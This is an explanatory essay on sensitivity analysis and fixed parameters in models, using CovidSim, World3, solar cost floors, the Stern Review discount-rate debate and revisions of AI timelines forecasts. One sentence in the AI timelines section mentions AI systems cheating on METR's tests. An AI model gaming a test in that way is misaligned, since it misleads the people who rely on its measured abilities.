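CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates individuals who can infect one another at home, at work, at school and elsewhere. The British government relied partly on the model when choosing its response to COVID-19 in March and April 2020. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues tested how uncertainty about the model's inputs affected its predictions.

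Edeling's group counted 940 parameters, far too many to vary together. Many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the group chose 60 to test and gave each a flat distribution, with limits taken from data or expert opinion. Their sampling method started with very few values for every parameter, then added runs only where a simple approximation predicted the model's output badly. The group kept the 19 parameters for which the method added runs at least once in three exploratory rounds.

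The group then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, which differed in how fast the virus spread and in how many intensive care cases triggered restrictions. Even with only 1,000 rows, the table method described above would have required 21,000 runs per scenario.

Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half the variance in predicted deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before infected people isolate, and the latent period, during which people have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on. The latent period mattered most at the start of the epidemic and little afterwards, so the ranking depends on when the analyst measures the output. The first-order indices for all 19 parameters added up to a little under 0.8 in one scenario and about 0.9 in the other, which leaves a modest share of the variance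 for interactions.

Judgement removed 880 of the 921 parameters before any of these runs, in some cases because they were irrelevant to the scenario. The sampling method removed only the other 41, so these runs don't show that all 921 are unimportant.

For the first scenario, a single run with default values gave 8,700 deaths in Imperial's original report and 9,500 with the updated code. The average over the new runs was almost double that, and the distribution had a long tail that reached five or six times the original figure. In the second scenario, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but some combinations of plausible inputs reached that number in under 200. Neither distribution matched the deaths Britain later recorded, so the parameter uncertainty the group tested accounted for only part of the model's error.

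Edeling's group also measured how much the model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. They calculated each quantity's relative uncertainty by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This averaged 0.20 for the 19 inputs, 0.61 for predicted deaths in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second. The model therefore roughly tripled relative uncertainty in the first scenario and roughly doubled it in the second.

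This ratio needs careful interpretation because it compares the output's relative uncertainty with the average for the inputs. In the simple horizon model, relative uncertainty is 0.53 for the doubling time, 0.14 for the number of doublings and 0.56 for the wait. The ratio is 1.7, although the wait is hardly more uncertain than the doubling time alone, because the better-known number of doublings lowers the average. Some of CovidSim's magnification could have the same cause, though an epidemic's exponential growth should also turn small differences into large ones.

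### Small changes to World3

An older dispute shows why the frequency of a combination of inputs matters as well as its effect. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model called World3 to study population, industry, farming, pollution and natural resources. In the model's standard run, which continued the trends of the time, resources ran short and the world's population fell sharply during the twenty-first century.

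Critics soon objected that the model was too sensitive to its inputs. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) reviews two studies. In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh changed parameters one at a time to find the most sensitive ones, then changed several of those together. They reported that changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 was enough to avert the population collapse. Their three-parameter tests altered the capital needed to produce a unit of industrial output, the share of that output going to consumption, and the lifetime of industrial capital. In 1977, Austin and Cottler wrote that a model this sensitive to small variations was of "little practical interest".

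Heath and colleagues ran World3 a million times with random values for its parameters. They took standard deviations from the original data where they could and assigned them by rule where data were scarce. For example, a parameter that came from intuition or a single source got a standard deviation of 15% to 20% of its value. By 2030, population varied by 3.76 billion people across the middle 90% of runs, compared with a peak of about 7 billion in the standard run. But in more than 95% of runs the curves had nearly the same shape as in the standard run, and runs without a sharp decline were rare.

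Both findings can be true. Vermeulen and de Jongh chose sensitive parameters and moved them in directions that reinforced one another, a combination that random sampling seldom produces. If the three parameters vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10%, all three will move at least 10% in those directions in only 0.4% of runs.

That defence of World3 depends on the parameters being independent, as Heath and colleagues assumed. If the three helpful changes were correlated at 0.7, all three would occur together in about 6% of runs. The stable shape may also depend heavily on the equations. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes some kind of collapse nearly certain whatever the parameters are.

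### When inputs are correlated

Correlation is also a problem for the indices themselves, because the variance can be divided as described above only when the inputs are independent. AI 2027's second method draws the gaps between test performance and real work with a correlation of 0.7. Suppose there are two such gaps, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 months. The variance of their sum is 100 + 100 + 2 × 0.7 × 100 = 340, where the third term comes from the correlation.

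If a forecaster learns the size of the first gap, they also learn something about the second, whose variance falls from 100 to 51. Only 51 of the original variance of 340 then remains, so the first gap has a first-order index of 0.85, as does the second. Each gap has a total-order index of 51/340, or 0.15, which is smaller than its first-order index and would be impossible with independent inputs. The first-order indices add up to 1.7 and the total-order indices to 0.3, so neither set divides the variance into parts.

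One remedy is to treat correlated parameters as a single input. An analyst could compute one index for all of AI 2027's correlated gaps and separate indices for the inputs drawn independently of them. This gives valid shares but doesn't show which gap matters most.

Shapley effects, which come from game theory, do divide the variance among correlated inputs. If an analyst learns the parameters' values one at a time, each parameter gets credit for the variance that learning it removes. Its Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, each gap removes 85% of the variance if learned first and 15% if learned second, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.5, and the two add up to 1.

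A drawback of Shapley effects is their less obvious meaning. Suppose a model uses only the first gap, but the analyst includes the second in the calculation. The second gap would get a Shapley effect of about 0.25 just because it is correlated with the first, even though changing it would not move the forecast. That may suit someone deciding what to research, since measuring the second gap would tell them something, but it would mislead someone trying to understand the equations.

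### Dates with long tails

Puy and colleagues also note that variance may not be the best measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. This matters for AI timelines because forecast dates are often both. After the May 2025 update, Lifland's version of the gaps method had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095, so the interval extended 4 years before the median and 65 years after it.

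The three growth curves that Lifland and Jurkovic used show how much the tail of a distribution can add to its variance. At Lifland's central values, the subexponential curve gives a wait of 168 months, compared with 37 and 73 for the other two. It has a probability of only 10% but contributes about 70% of the variance among the three waits. An analysis of that variance would mostly explain why some runs end very late. If some runs never reach the milestone, the variance also depends on the date the analyst assigns them.

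Taking logarithms removes the interaction, because the logarithm of the wait is the logarithm of *d* plus the logarithm of *N*. In the first example, the indices become 0.93 and 0.07. Some other methods do not use variance. PAWN, developed by Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener, compares the output's cumulative distribution with the one that results from fixing a single input, and measures the largest gap between the two curves.

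Readers often care about a particular deadline, though, and then it is more natural to analyse the probability of arrival before that date. With the ranges from the first example, the simple horizon model gives an 11% probability that the wait is over by December 2027, 33 months after the starting point. Knowing that 10 doublings were needed would raise that probability to 23%, and knowing that 16.3 were needed would lower it to 4%.

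The Sobol indices for the yes-or-no outcome are quite different from those for the date. The first-order index is 0.70 for the doubling time and 0.03 for the number of doublings, and the interaction accounts for 0.27, compared with 0.02 for the date. If each doubling takes longer than 3.3 months, the deadline is missed even with only 10 doublings, and if each takes less than about 2 months, it is met even with 16.3. The required horizon therefore has a large effect on the outcome, but only when the doubling time is between those two values.

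Statisticians call this target sensitivity analysis. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) includes an application to a model of France's first COVID-19 outbreak, where the target might be more patients than hospitals can handle.

### Applying this to AI timelines

No academic paper appears to compute Sobol indices for an AI timelines model, though an analysis could exist on the forums and websites where these modellers publish much of their work. METR's plots for its simpler model vary all the parameters together but don't divide the variance among them. The Monte Carlo simulations of AI 2027 and the Full Takeoff Model are uncertainty analyses.

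Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the simpler models, because their developers already run them thousands of times. An analyst would need to handle the correlated gaps with one of the remedies above, and could also vary the growth curve, which AI 2027's simulation already draws at random.

Adding the growth curve to the first example illustrates what such an analysis might find. With Lifland's probabilities for the three curves, and still without research speedups, the first-order index is 0.48 for the doubling time, 0.34 for the curve and 0.03 for the number of doublings needed to reach the required horizon. Interactions account for the remaining 0.15. The curve, which the two-parameter version left out, matters far more here than the required horizon.

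Much of the curve's share comes from the unlikely subexponential runs. If the analyst drops them and divides their 10% equally between the other two curves, the index falls to 0.19 for the curve and rises to 0.70 for the doubling time. The subexponential curve matters much less to the probability of arrival by December 2027, which is 45% on the superexponential curve, 11% on the exponential one and 1% on the subexponential one. Most of the curve's effect on that probability comes from the choice between the first two.

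## Values fixed in advance

The growth curve had an index of 0.34 when it varied from run to run. In the two-parameter version its index would have been zero, because every run used the same curve. An input fixed at a single value adds nothing to the variance, so its first-order and total-order indices are both zero, however much the result depends on it.

Fixing one input also makes the others look more important. Suppose a forecaster sets the number of doublings at Lifland's 16.3 and varies only the doubling time. The doubling time then has an index of 1, although switching to Jurkovic's 10 doublings would shorten the average wait by 34 months. A one-at-a-time analysis also misses the effect of any input the modeller never varies.

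Some fixed values are constants, which are estimates of a fact entered without a range, such as the 10% by which each superexponential doubling shortened in AI 2027's original model. Others are floors or ceilings, which stop a quantity from going below or above a set level. A limit may have no effect in most runs and decide the result in the rest, so a small test change can easily fail to reveal its effect. A modeller may also enter a number for a value judgement that no measurement could supply, such as how much the welfare of people not yet born should count.

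Fixing a constant can be sensible. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) forecast energy costs with a three-parameter equation. They fixed one parameter, which governs how far one year's unexpected change in cost carries over into the next, at 0.19 for every technology. Their data series were too short to fit all three parameters without making the forecasts worse, and 0.19 had worked well across 50 technologies. They also held nuclear costs roughly flat, although their fit to past data showed them rising, because they wanted to be as optimistic about nuclear power as they could. This assumption works against their conclusion that a fast move to renewable energy would save money, so a reader who disputes the assumption has little reason to doubt the conclusion.

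### Minimum costs for solar power

Integrated assessment models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) draws on them for its reports. Many of them use Wright's law to project the cost of solar power, but with a floor that the cost may never go below. Usually the cost approaches the floor gradually, as in this formula:

cost = floor + (starting cost − floor) × (1 − *L*)^*n*

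Here *L* is the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling of capacity, and *n* is the number of doublings. In 2011 a solar power system cost about $4,007 per kilowatt on average, and the REMIND model had a floor of $853 (all figures in 2020 dollars). With a learning rate of 23%, four doublings would reduce the cost to $1,409 without the floor and $1,962 with it. The floor therefore raises the projected cost by 39%, even though that cost is still more than twice the floor.

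The floor also reduces the effect of other inputs. After eight doublings, raising the learning rate from 15% to 25% cuts the cost from $1,092 to $401 without a floor, a factor of 2.7. With the floor, the same change cuts it from $1,712 to $1,169, a factor of 1.5. Because of the floor, an analyst who varied only the learning rate would conclude that the projection was fairly robust.

Way and colleagues compiled 22 floors from papers published between 1997 and 2020. The table shows eight of them, with the average cost of a solar system in the year of publication.

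| Model and year | Floor ($ per kW) | Average cost that year ($ per kW) | When the average fell below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESSAGE, 1997 | 1,784 | 17,038 | 2016 |
| POLES, 2000 | 2,498 | 13,465 | by 2014 |
| MERGE-ETL, 2005 | 1,465 | 10,131 | 2017 |
| TIMES-G5, 2009 | 3,123 | 5,112 | 2012 |
| IMACLIM, 2012 | 1,274 | 3,021 | 2018 |
| POLES, 2014 (higher of two) | 2,626 | 2,393 | before publication |
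| GCAM, 2017 | 1,995 | 1,432 | before publication |
| REMIND, 2020 | 491 | 883 | not by 2020 |

By 2020 the average cost was below 10 of the 22 floors. It kept falling, and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2025) put it at $691 for 2024. After adjusting for roughly 20% inflation since 2020, that is about $580 in 2020 dollars, which is below 17 of the 22 floors. The other five floors date from 2016 or later.

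### Limits on growth

Modellers also cap how fast a technology can spread. Under Wright's law, such a cap also keeps costs up, since slower growth means fewer doublings of capacity. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, compares growth of 19% a year, which multiplies capacity by 5.7 in a decade, with growth of 38%, which multiplies it by 25. At the 23% learning rate he reports for solar modules, the slower path cuts module costs by 48% over the decade and the faster one by 70%. In many integrated assessment models, the higher cost then reduces the amount of solar power built, which slows the fall in cost further.

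Actual growth averaged 38% from 1998 to 2010. The International Energy Agency, whose scenarios modellers often use to calibrate their own, had projected growth of between 16% and 32%. Even Greenpeace, in scenarios from 2007 to 2010, wrongly expected growth to slow to between 24% and 32%.

The cost of solar systems also fell much faster than projected. For a comparison project called AMPERE, nine modelling teams reported 2,905 projections of how fast it would fall between 2010 and 2020. Way and colleagues found that the average projected fall was 2.6% a year and that none reached 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have reduced the cost to 77% of its original level, but the actual rate reduced it to 20%. A reader who used the spread of the projections to measure uncertainty would have ruled out the actual rate.

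Modellers call these results projections, not forecasts, because they depend on assumed policies. That is a fair defence of any one scenario but a weaker one of the whole set, because projected costs were also too high in the scenarios with the most ambitious climate policies and the fastest technical progress.

It is harder to say how much of the error came from the limits. Way and colleagues think they were probably an important cause, and point out that such limits always push forecasts towards higher costs and less deployment. Creutzig gives other causes: the models reduced a mixture of subsidies and mandates to something like a single carbon price, left out consumers who would pay extra for panels on their own roofs, and were too optimistic about the cost of competing technologies. Experts asked directly for cost forecasts were also too pessimistic about most energy technologies, even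 though no model's floor constrained them. Separating the causes would require rerunning the old models with looser limits, which Way and colleagues suggest as future work.

### Why modellers set the limits

Wright's law posed a problem for the modellers because it creates a loop in a model that minimises the present and future costs of an energy system together. Building more solar panels makes them cheaper, which makes it worth building still more. Without limits, the model's results may show panels being built faster than factories, grids or planning offices could plausibly manage. The loop can also give the equations several solutions, which is a problem for models of the whole economy.

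Others justified a cost floor by arguing that learning slows as a technology matures, and that some parts of a power plant, such as a wind farm's access roads, don't get cheaper with experience. Way and colleagues reply that they see no obvious slowing in a database of more than 100 technologies. They accept that a floor may be right for energy from crops, since farmers will grow food instead if the price of energy gets too low.

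These reasons justify having a limit, but they don't determine where it should be. Way and colleagues found no hard evidence for the particular floors in the papers they checked, and concluded that most of them probably came from the modellers' own judgement.

Modellers have since lowered many of these floors. REMIND's floor went from $853 in 2011 to $656 in 2015 and $491 in 2020, but its developers gave little explanation of how they arrived at each new value. Way and colleagues found that the solar costs in the database for the IPCC's 2022 report were still biased upwards.

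For *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, the 2017 paper that his article summarises, Creutzig and his colleagues ran REMIND with updated costs and with floors of $491 and $245. Solar power supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050 with the higher floor and up to 50% with the lower one. Lowering the floor, which earlier studies often held fixed, therefore raised solar's share by up to 20 percentage points. An earlier comparison of scenarios for the IPCC had given a share of between 5% and 17%.

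A cost floor can also be estimated from data. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of each technology into parts. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades of records. If both trends continue, wind power will never cost much less than $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, modules and the remaining costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so the same method gives no floor. The median forecast for solar in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour, or $12 to $15 if growth slows as the market fills up. Farmer was one of Way's co-authors, so this is not an independent check on the decision by Way and co-authors to leave floors out.

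Even the floor for wind needs care. According to *Renewable power generation costs 2025*, new onshore wind power already cost $33 per megawatt-hour on average in 2025. That average may not be comparable with the floor, because it gives more weight to countries that build more, and about three-quarters of the new wind capacity was in China, whose turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones. According to the same report, solar power cost $44 per megawatt-hour in both 2024 and 2025. One flat year is weak evidence of a floor, since solar costs also stopped falling in the mid-2000s and then fell steeply.

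### The discount rate

Better data can correct a floor cost but may not settle the discount rate, which economists use to compare money at different dates. At a rate *r*, $100 of damage a century from now has a present value of 100 / (1 + *r*)^100 dollars, which is about $25 if *r* is 1.4% and about 50 cents if *r* is 5.5%. An economist who uses the lower rate would therefore pay about fifty times as much to prevent the same damage as one who uses the higher rate.

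These were the rates in a dispute over the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. Stern concluded that strong early action would cost far less than the damage it prevented. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first climate-economy models, argued that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. Both men used a standard formula:

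*r* = δ + *ηg*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The parameter *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, so a high *η* gives less weight to damage that falls on wealthier descendants. The parameter *δ* is the pure rate of time preference, which lowers the weight of future welfare just because it is in the future.

| | δ | *η* | *g* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
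| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, identified δ as the crucial parameter in Stern's result. Stern set it just above zero, at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts 90% as much as the same welfare today, compared with 23% at Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%.

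Stern thought δ should express an ethical principle. In his view, a person's date of birth is no reason to count their welfare for less, and market interest rates can't settle the matter because people not yet born don't take part in markets. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people actually get on their investments. If other investments earn 5.5% a year, 47 cents invested today will grow to $100 in a century, so anyone who spends $25 today to prevent $100 of damage then leaves the future poorer than it could have been. This argument depends on somebody making the other investment and keeping it for the whole century.

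Near-zero time preference also drew ethical objections. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) argued that it discriminates against people alive now. In *Beyond the Stern Review*, Hourcade, Ambrosi and Dumas (2012) thought that the debate over these parameters raised real ethical questions but that economists were neglecting other factors that determine the damage from climate change.

Stern's main simulation drew many climate and damage parameters at random but kept δ and η fixed. Its ranges therefore reflected his uncertainty about the climate and the economy, but not about δ and η, the values his critics disputed most. After the first criticisms, Stern's team published results for other values and argued that the conclusions still held.

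In *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (2010), Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice D'Hombres disagreed, arguing that the estimated losses varied so much across plausible inputs that a sensitivity analysis added afterwards could not support the claim of robustness. They did not side with Nordhaus either, since the same spread undermined any precise comparison of costs and benefits over a century. Borgonovo, Anderson and colleagues (2012) cite them for the warning that the public and policymakers may reject a model if its developers don't properly assess and communicate its uncertainties.

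One can accept this criticism without assuming that modellers act in bad faith. *Whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a reply to similar complaints about environmental models, suggests that modellers who test only some of their uncertainties may lack the computing power, time or statistical training to test more.

### Pindyck's criticism and the replies

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, attacked climate-economy models more broadly in articles published in 2013 and 2017. The discount rate was his first example of an input that modellers choose more or less arbitrarily and that has a huge effect on the result. He made the same complaint about damage functions, the equations that convert a rise in temperature into an economic loss, which he thought had almost no basis in theory or data. He added that we can learn very little from the models about catastrophic outcomes, which could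 matter more than anything else. He argued that modellers have so much freedom that they can obtain almost any result, and that the equations then make it look more scientific than it is.

Two articles in the same 2017 journal issue defended the models. John Weyant argued that the models' main use is to show how policies compare and how the results depend on the assumptions, which doesn't require an accurate prediction of the next century. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock supported the models' continued use in American regulation, where agencies have to put some value on the damage from emissions. An agency that refuses to choose a value because the models are poor is in effect using zero. Metcalf and Stock also called for better research on damages.

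Weyant's defence works when people use the models to produce a table of results under several assumptions, but a single published figure for the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't show readers what it depends on. Pindyck proposed relying more on experts' judgements about the chance of a catastrophe. That avoids the damage functions, but someone would still need a discount rate to compare a loss next century with a cost today.

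His charge that a modeller can get almost any result can also be tested one model at a time. Way and colleagues calculated how much the world would save by replacing fossil fuels quickly, leaving out the benefits of a cooler climate. The expected saving was about $12 trillion at Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and about $5 trillion at 5%. The probability that the fast transition would be cheaper was roughly 80% whatever the rate. An analyst could more than halve the expected saving by choosing a higher rate but could not turn it into a loss.

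### Ranges and separate cases

Way and colleagues gave each future technology cost a probability distribution and drew from it in a Monte Carlo simulation, because these costs are matters of fact that nobody knows yet. For the discount rate, they instead reported a separate result for each value.

The difference depends on whether the value can eventually be observed. If a modeller gives a 30% chance to solar power costing less than $10 per megawatt-hour in 2050, people in 2050 will be able to check the cost. No observation could show whether δ should be 0.1%. Some philosophers do assign probabilities to ethical views, but a modeller who does this inside a simulation is making another ethical judgement, and readers will see only the combined result.

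The blended answer, which neither Stern nor Nordhaus would accept, also depends on what the modeller averages. Averaging the two present values of $100 of damage, $25 and 47 cents, gives about $12.70. Averaging the two rates gives 3.45%, and at that rate the damage is worth about $3.40.

The discount rate also depends on a factual guess about how fast consumption will grow. A modeller can use a range of growth rates within each ethical case. Here is the present value of the same $100 of damage if consumption grows by 1% or 2% a year.

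| | Growth of 1% | Growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ and *η* | $33 | $13 |
| Nordhaus's δ and *η* | $3.20 | $0.47 |

Uncertainty about growth changes the value by a factor of 2.7 in Stern's case and 6.8 in Nordhaus's. The factor is larger in Nordhaus's case because a higher *η* makes growth matter more. The two cases' ranges of values don't overlap, so no discovery about future growth within this range would bring Stern and Nordhaus into agreement. Combining all four cells into a single distribution would hide this gap.

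Nordhaus, though, thinks the whole discount rate should be measured from markets, and so it should have a range like any other estimate. A modeller who shows it only as a set of ethical cases has sided with Stern in treating it as an ethical choice. The fairest presentation would probably include a market-based case, with a range for the market return, alongside the ethical ones.

In 2010, an American government working group estimated the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. It averaged its results over three models and several scenarios for growth and emissions, but reported them separately for each discount rate. Its central estimates were about $5 a tonne at 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%.

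Most of the judged parameters in AI timelines models are factual guesses, so they should have ranges. Others are conventions that more data would not settle, such as whether a horizon means success at 50% or 80% of tasks, or whether an AI system that cheats on a test has failed it. METR gave three separate horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each treatment of cheating, and an average of the three would not have corresponded to any of those treatments.

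## How revised judgements have moved AI timelines

Since 2020, revisions to AI timelines models have moved their forecasts by between a few months and about two decades. A date can move because someone has measured an input better, the modeller has changed their mind about a value that nobody can measure, or the equations have changed. Sometimes the modeller also changes the milestone, so the old and new dates describe different events. Comparing successive versions shows roughly how much each change contributed.

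### The biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020. By "transformative" she meant having at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody could measure this requirement, so she considered six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity. Epoch AI summarises them:

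- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation performed over the course of evolution since the first neurons.
- Three neural network anchors start from the brain's processing speed and use trends from existing AI systems to estimate how much training a system of that size would need.
- The genome anchor assumes that the system has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

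*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts Cotra's median requirement at about 10²⁷ operations for the lifetime anchor and 10³³ for the genome anchor. The evolution anchor gave the highest requirement.

Cotra gave most weight to the neural network anchors, for which she used this formula:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the system performs per second. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶ operations, which she set at ten times her estimate for the brain because she judged the AI designs of 2020 to be less sophisticated. *P* is the number of adjustable values in the system, about 3 × 10¹⁴. *K* and α describe how the amount of training grows with *P*. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the system must run before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. *H* differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks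 a finished system can do.

*H* was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered values from one second to several years plausible. Because *H* multiplies everything else, increasing it from one second to one year raises the requirement by 7.5 orders of magnitude. Her medians for the neural network anchors therefore ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

She gave each of the six hypotheses a probability. These added up to 90%, and she reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. Together with her projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms, these probabilities gave a median of 2050.

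*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, mainly because she now required less of the AI system. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost any job a remote worker can do. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. If people would need ten years to get from automating AI research to automating remote work, AI systems that speed up research tenfold would need only one.

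The lower bar also made short effective horizons seem more plausible to her, since a system that automates AI research might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little new evidence that training a system to learn that efficiently would take less compute than she had thought. This part of the revision therefore came mostly from a new milestone and new judgements, and little of it came from new measurements.

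### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander bases much of his retrospective on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models against Epoch AI's data. In both models, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but the real figure was 10.7-fold. Each year, the computation used in training grew 3.6-fold, and better algorithms made each unit of it three times as useful. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, though they didn't account for longer training runs. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by only 30% a year.

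Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years, while correcting everything shortens it to 12. The calculation leaves out much of Cotra's model, which gave a later date, but it supports Alexander's conclusion that fixing one parameter would have brought the forecast close to what many people in the field expect now.

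Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can't directly optimise the computation needed to train a transformative system before anyone has trained one.

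Her adjustment from 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold accounted for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other two-thirds came from the study's figure, which was already much too low before she adjusted it. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching the 2012 classifier was an easy task.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised the model for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of distributions, which made its forecast overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis over such distributions could have identified the crucial terms. That is plausible, but the analysis might not have produced the right date. The other evidence Cotra cited suggested halving times of 13 to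 36 months, or improvements of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. A range drawn from that evidence would have shown that algorithmic efficiency mattered, but it would have excluded the actual improvement of threefold a year.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had nearly found the problem. He argued that many of the elaborate model's parameters were rough guesses and that its results depended on one or two of them. His main example was the continuing fall in hardware prices, and he mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

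Other critics had concentrated on the anchors, which Alexander thinks mattered little. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That depends on the weights Cotra chose, and others could have changed the date a lot. At 3.6-fold annual growth, each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years, so the seven orders between her shortest and longest neural network horizons amount to about 13 years.

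No one yet knows whether the anchors were right. Forecasters can compare growth rates with data every year, but they will learn the training requirement only when somebody builds the system. Alexander uses METR's measurements to argue that a horizon of seconds is too short and one of years is probably unnecessary, but they are only indirect evidence about Cotra's *H*, which concerns how much training a system needs.

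### Re-running the Full Takeoff Model

When Davidson compared the Full Takeoff Model with biological anchors, the feedback from automated research brought the central date forward by six years. Alexander puts the effect at ten years, from 2053 to 2043, but he compares headline medians, so his figure may also include differences in the inputs.

Later forecasters kept Davidson's equations but changed the inputs. AI Futures Project reports that the original date for human-level AI in Davidson's model was 2040, and that newer data on computation and algorithms move it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. It gives a date of 2034 for the GATE model with its median parameters.

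Alexander reports that Crox's re-run gave 2030 and attributes the change to Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox also changed a judged parameter. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and inferred that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶. He considered 1% to 10% a reasonable range for the share and admitted the estimate was hard to ground in data.

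| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth in computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Share of research AI can already automate | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The date of 2030 is his average over several scenarios, while the last row is his central case. The measured growth rates alone bring the date forward by more than five years, and the new estimate of present automation alone by eight. Their combined effect is smaller than the sum of the two, because faster growth covers the four orders of magnitude between the old and new requirements more quickly. Someone who accepts all of Epoch AI's data but thinks 2024 systems could automate almost none of AI research would still forecast a date in the 2030s.

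### Five years later in eight months

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision, by contrast, moved its forecast later. With Lifland's parameters at their medians and assuming superexponential growth, the AI 2027 model had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new AI Futures Model forecast one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference of about five years as follows.

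| Change | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Updated estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | about 1 year | Data and judged values |
| Weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone | about 2 years | Structure, including a corrected bug |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff | about 1 year | Projections |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input to research | about 1 year | Structure |

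New equations therefore account for about three of the five years. The contribution of new measurements is harder to isolate, but the project attributes 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total, to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier median had implied. The project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

The two-year item has two parts. First, the old model did not properly allow for diminishing returns to software research. The same flaw was behind the largest change in Lifland's May 2025 update. If AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency in the old model would grow twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate falls back.

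Second, the old model overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before reaching the superhuman coder milestone. It assumed that a system halfway to the milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would also be halfway in the logarithm of the research speedup. If the speedup starts at 1x and reaches 9x at the milestone, the halfway system provides 3x. The new model gives lower speedups before the milestone. A bug in the old code caused half of this difference and the choice of interpolation method caused the other half, so the bug accounts for only part of the two years.

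Adding experiments as an input has a similar effect. The AI 2027 model assumed research depended only on labour, so each extra automated programmer helped. In the newer model, researchers also need computing power to run experiments, which automating programming doesn't supply.

The five-year total depends on which version of the old model is the starting point. The project used the superexponential version because the new model's median parameters also imply superexponential growth. Starting from the exponential version, which gave September 2028, would have made the difference 3.25 years. Introducing the revisions in a different order could also change the sizes of the individual items, because the revisions interact.

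Old and new forecasts are easy to compare wrongly, as press coverage of the new model showed. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that the *Guardian* and other outlets had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model gives at median parameters. Some outlets also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's values. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring from 2027, the scenario's year, would make the change look a year larger.

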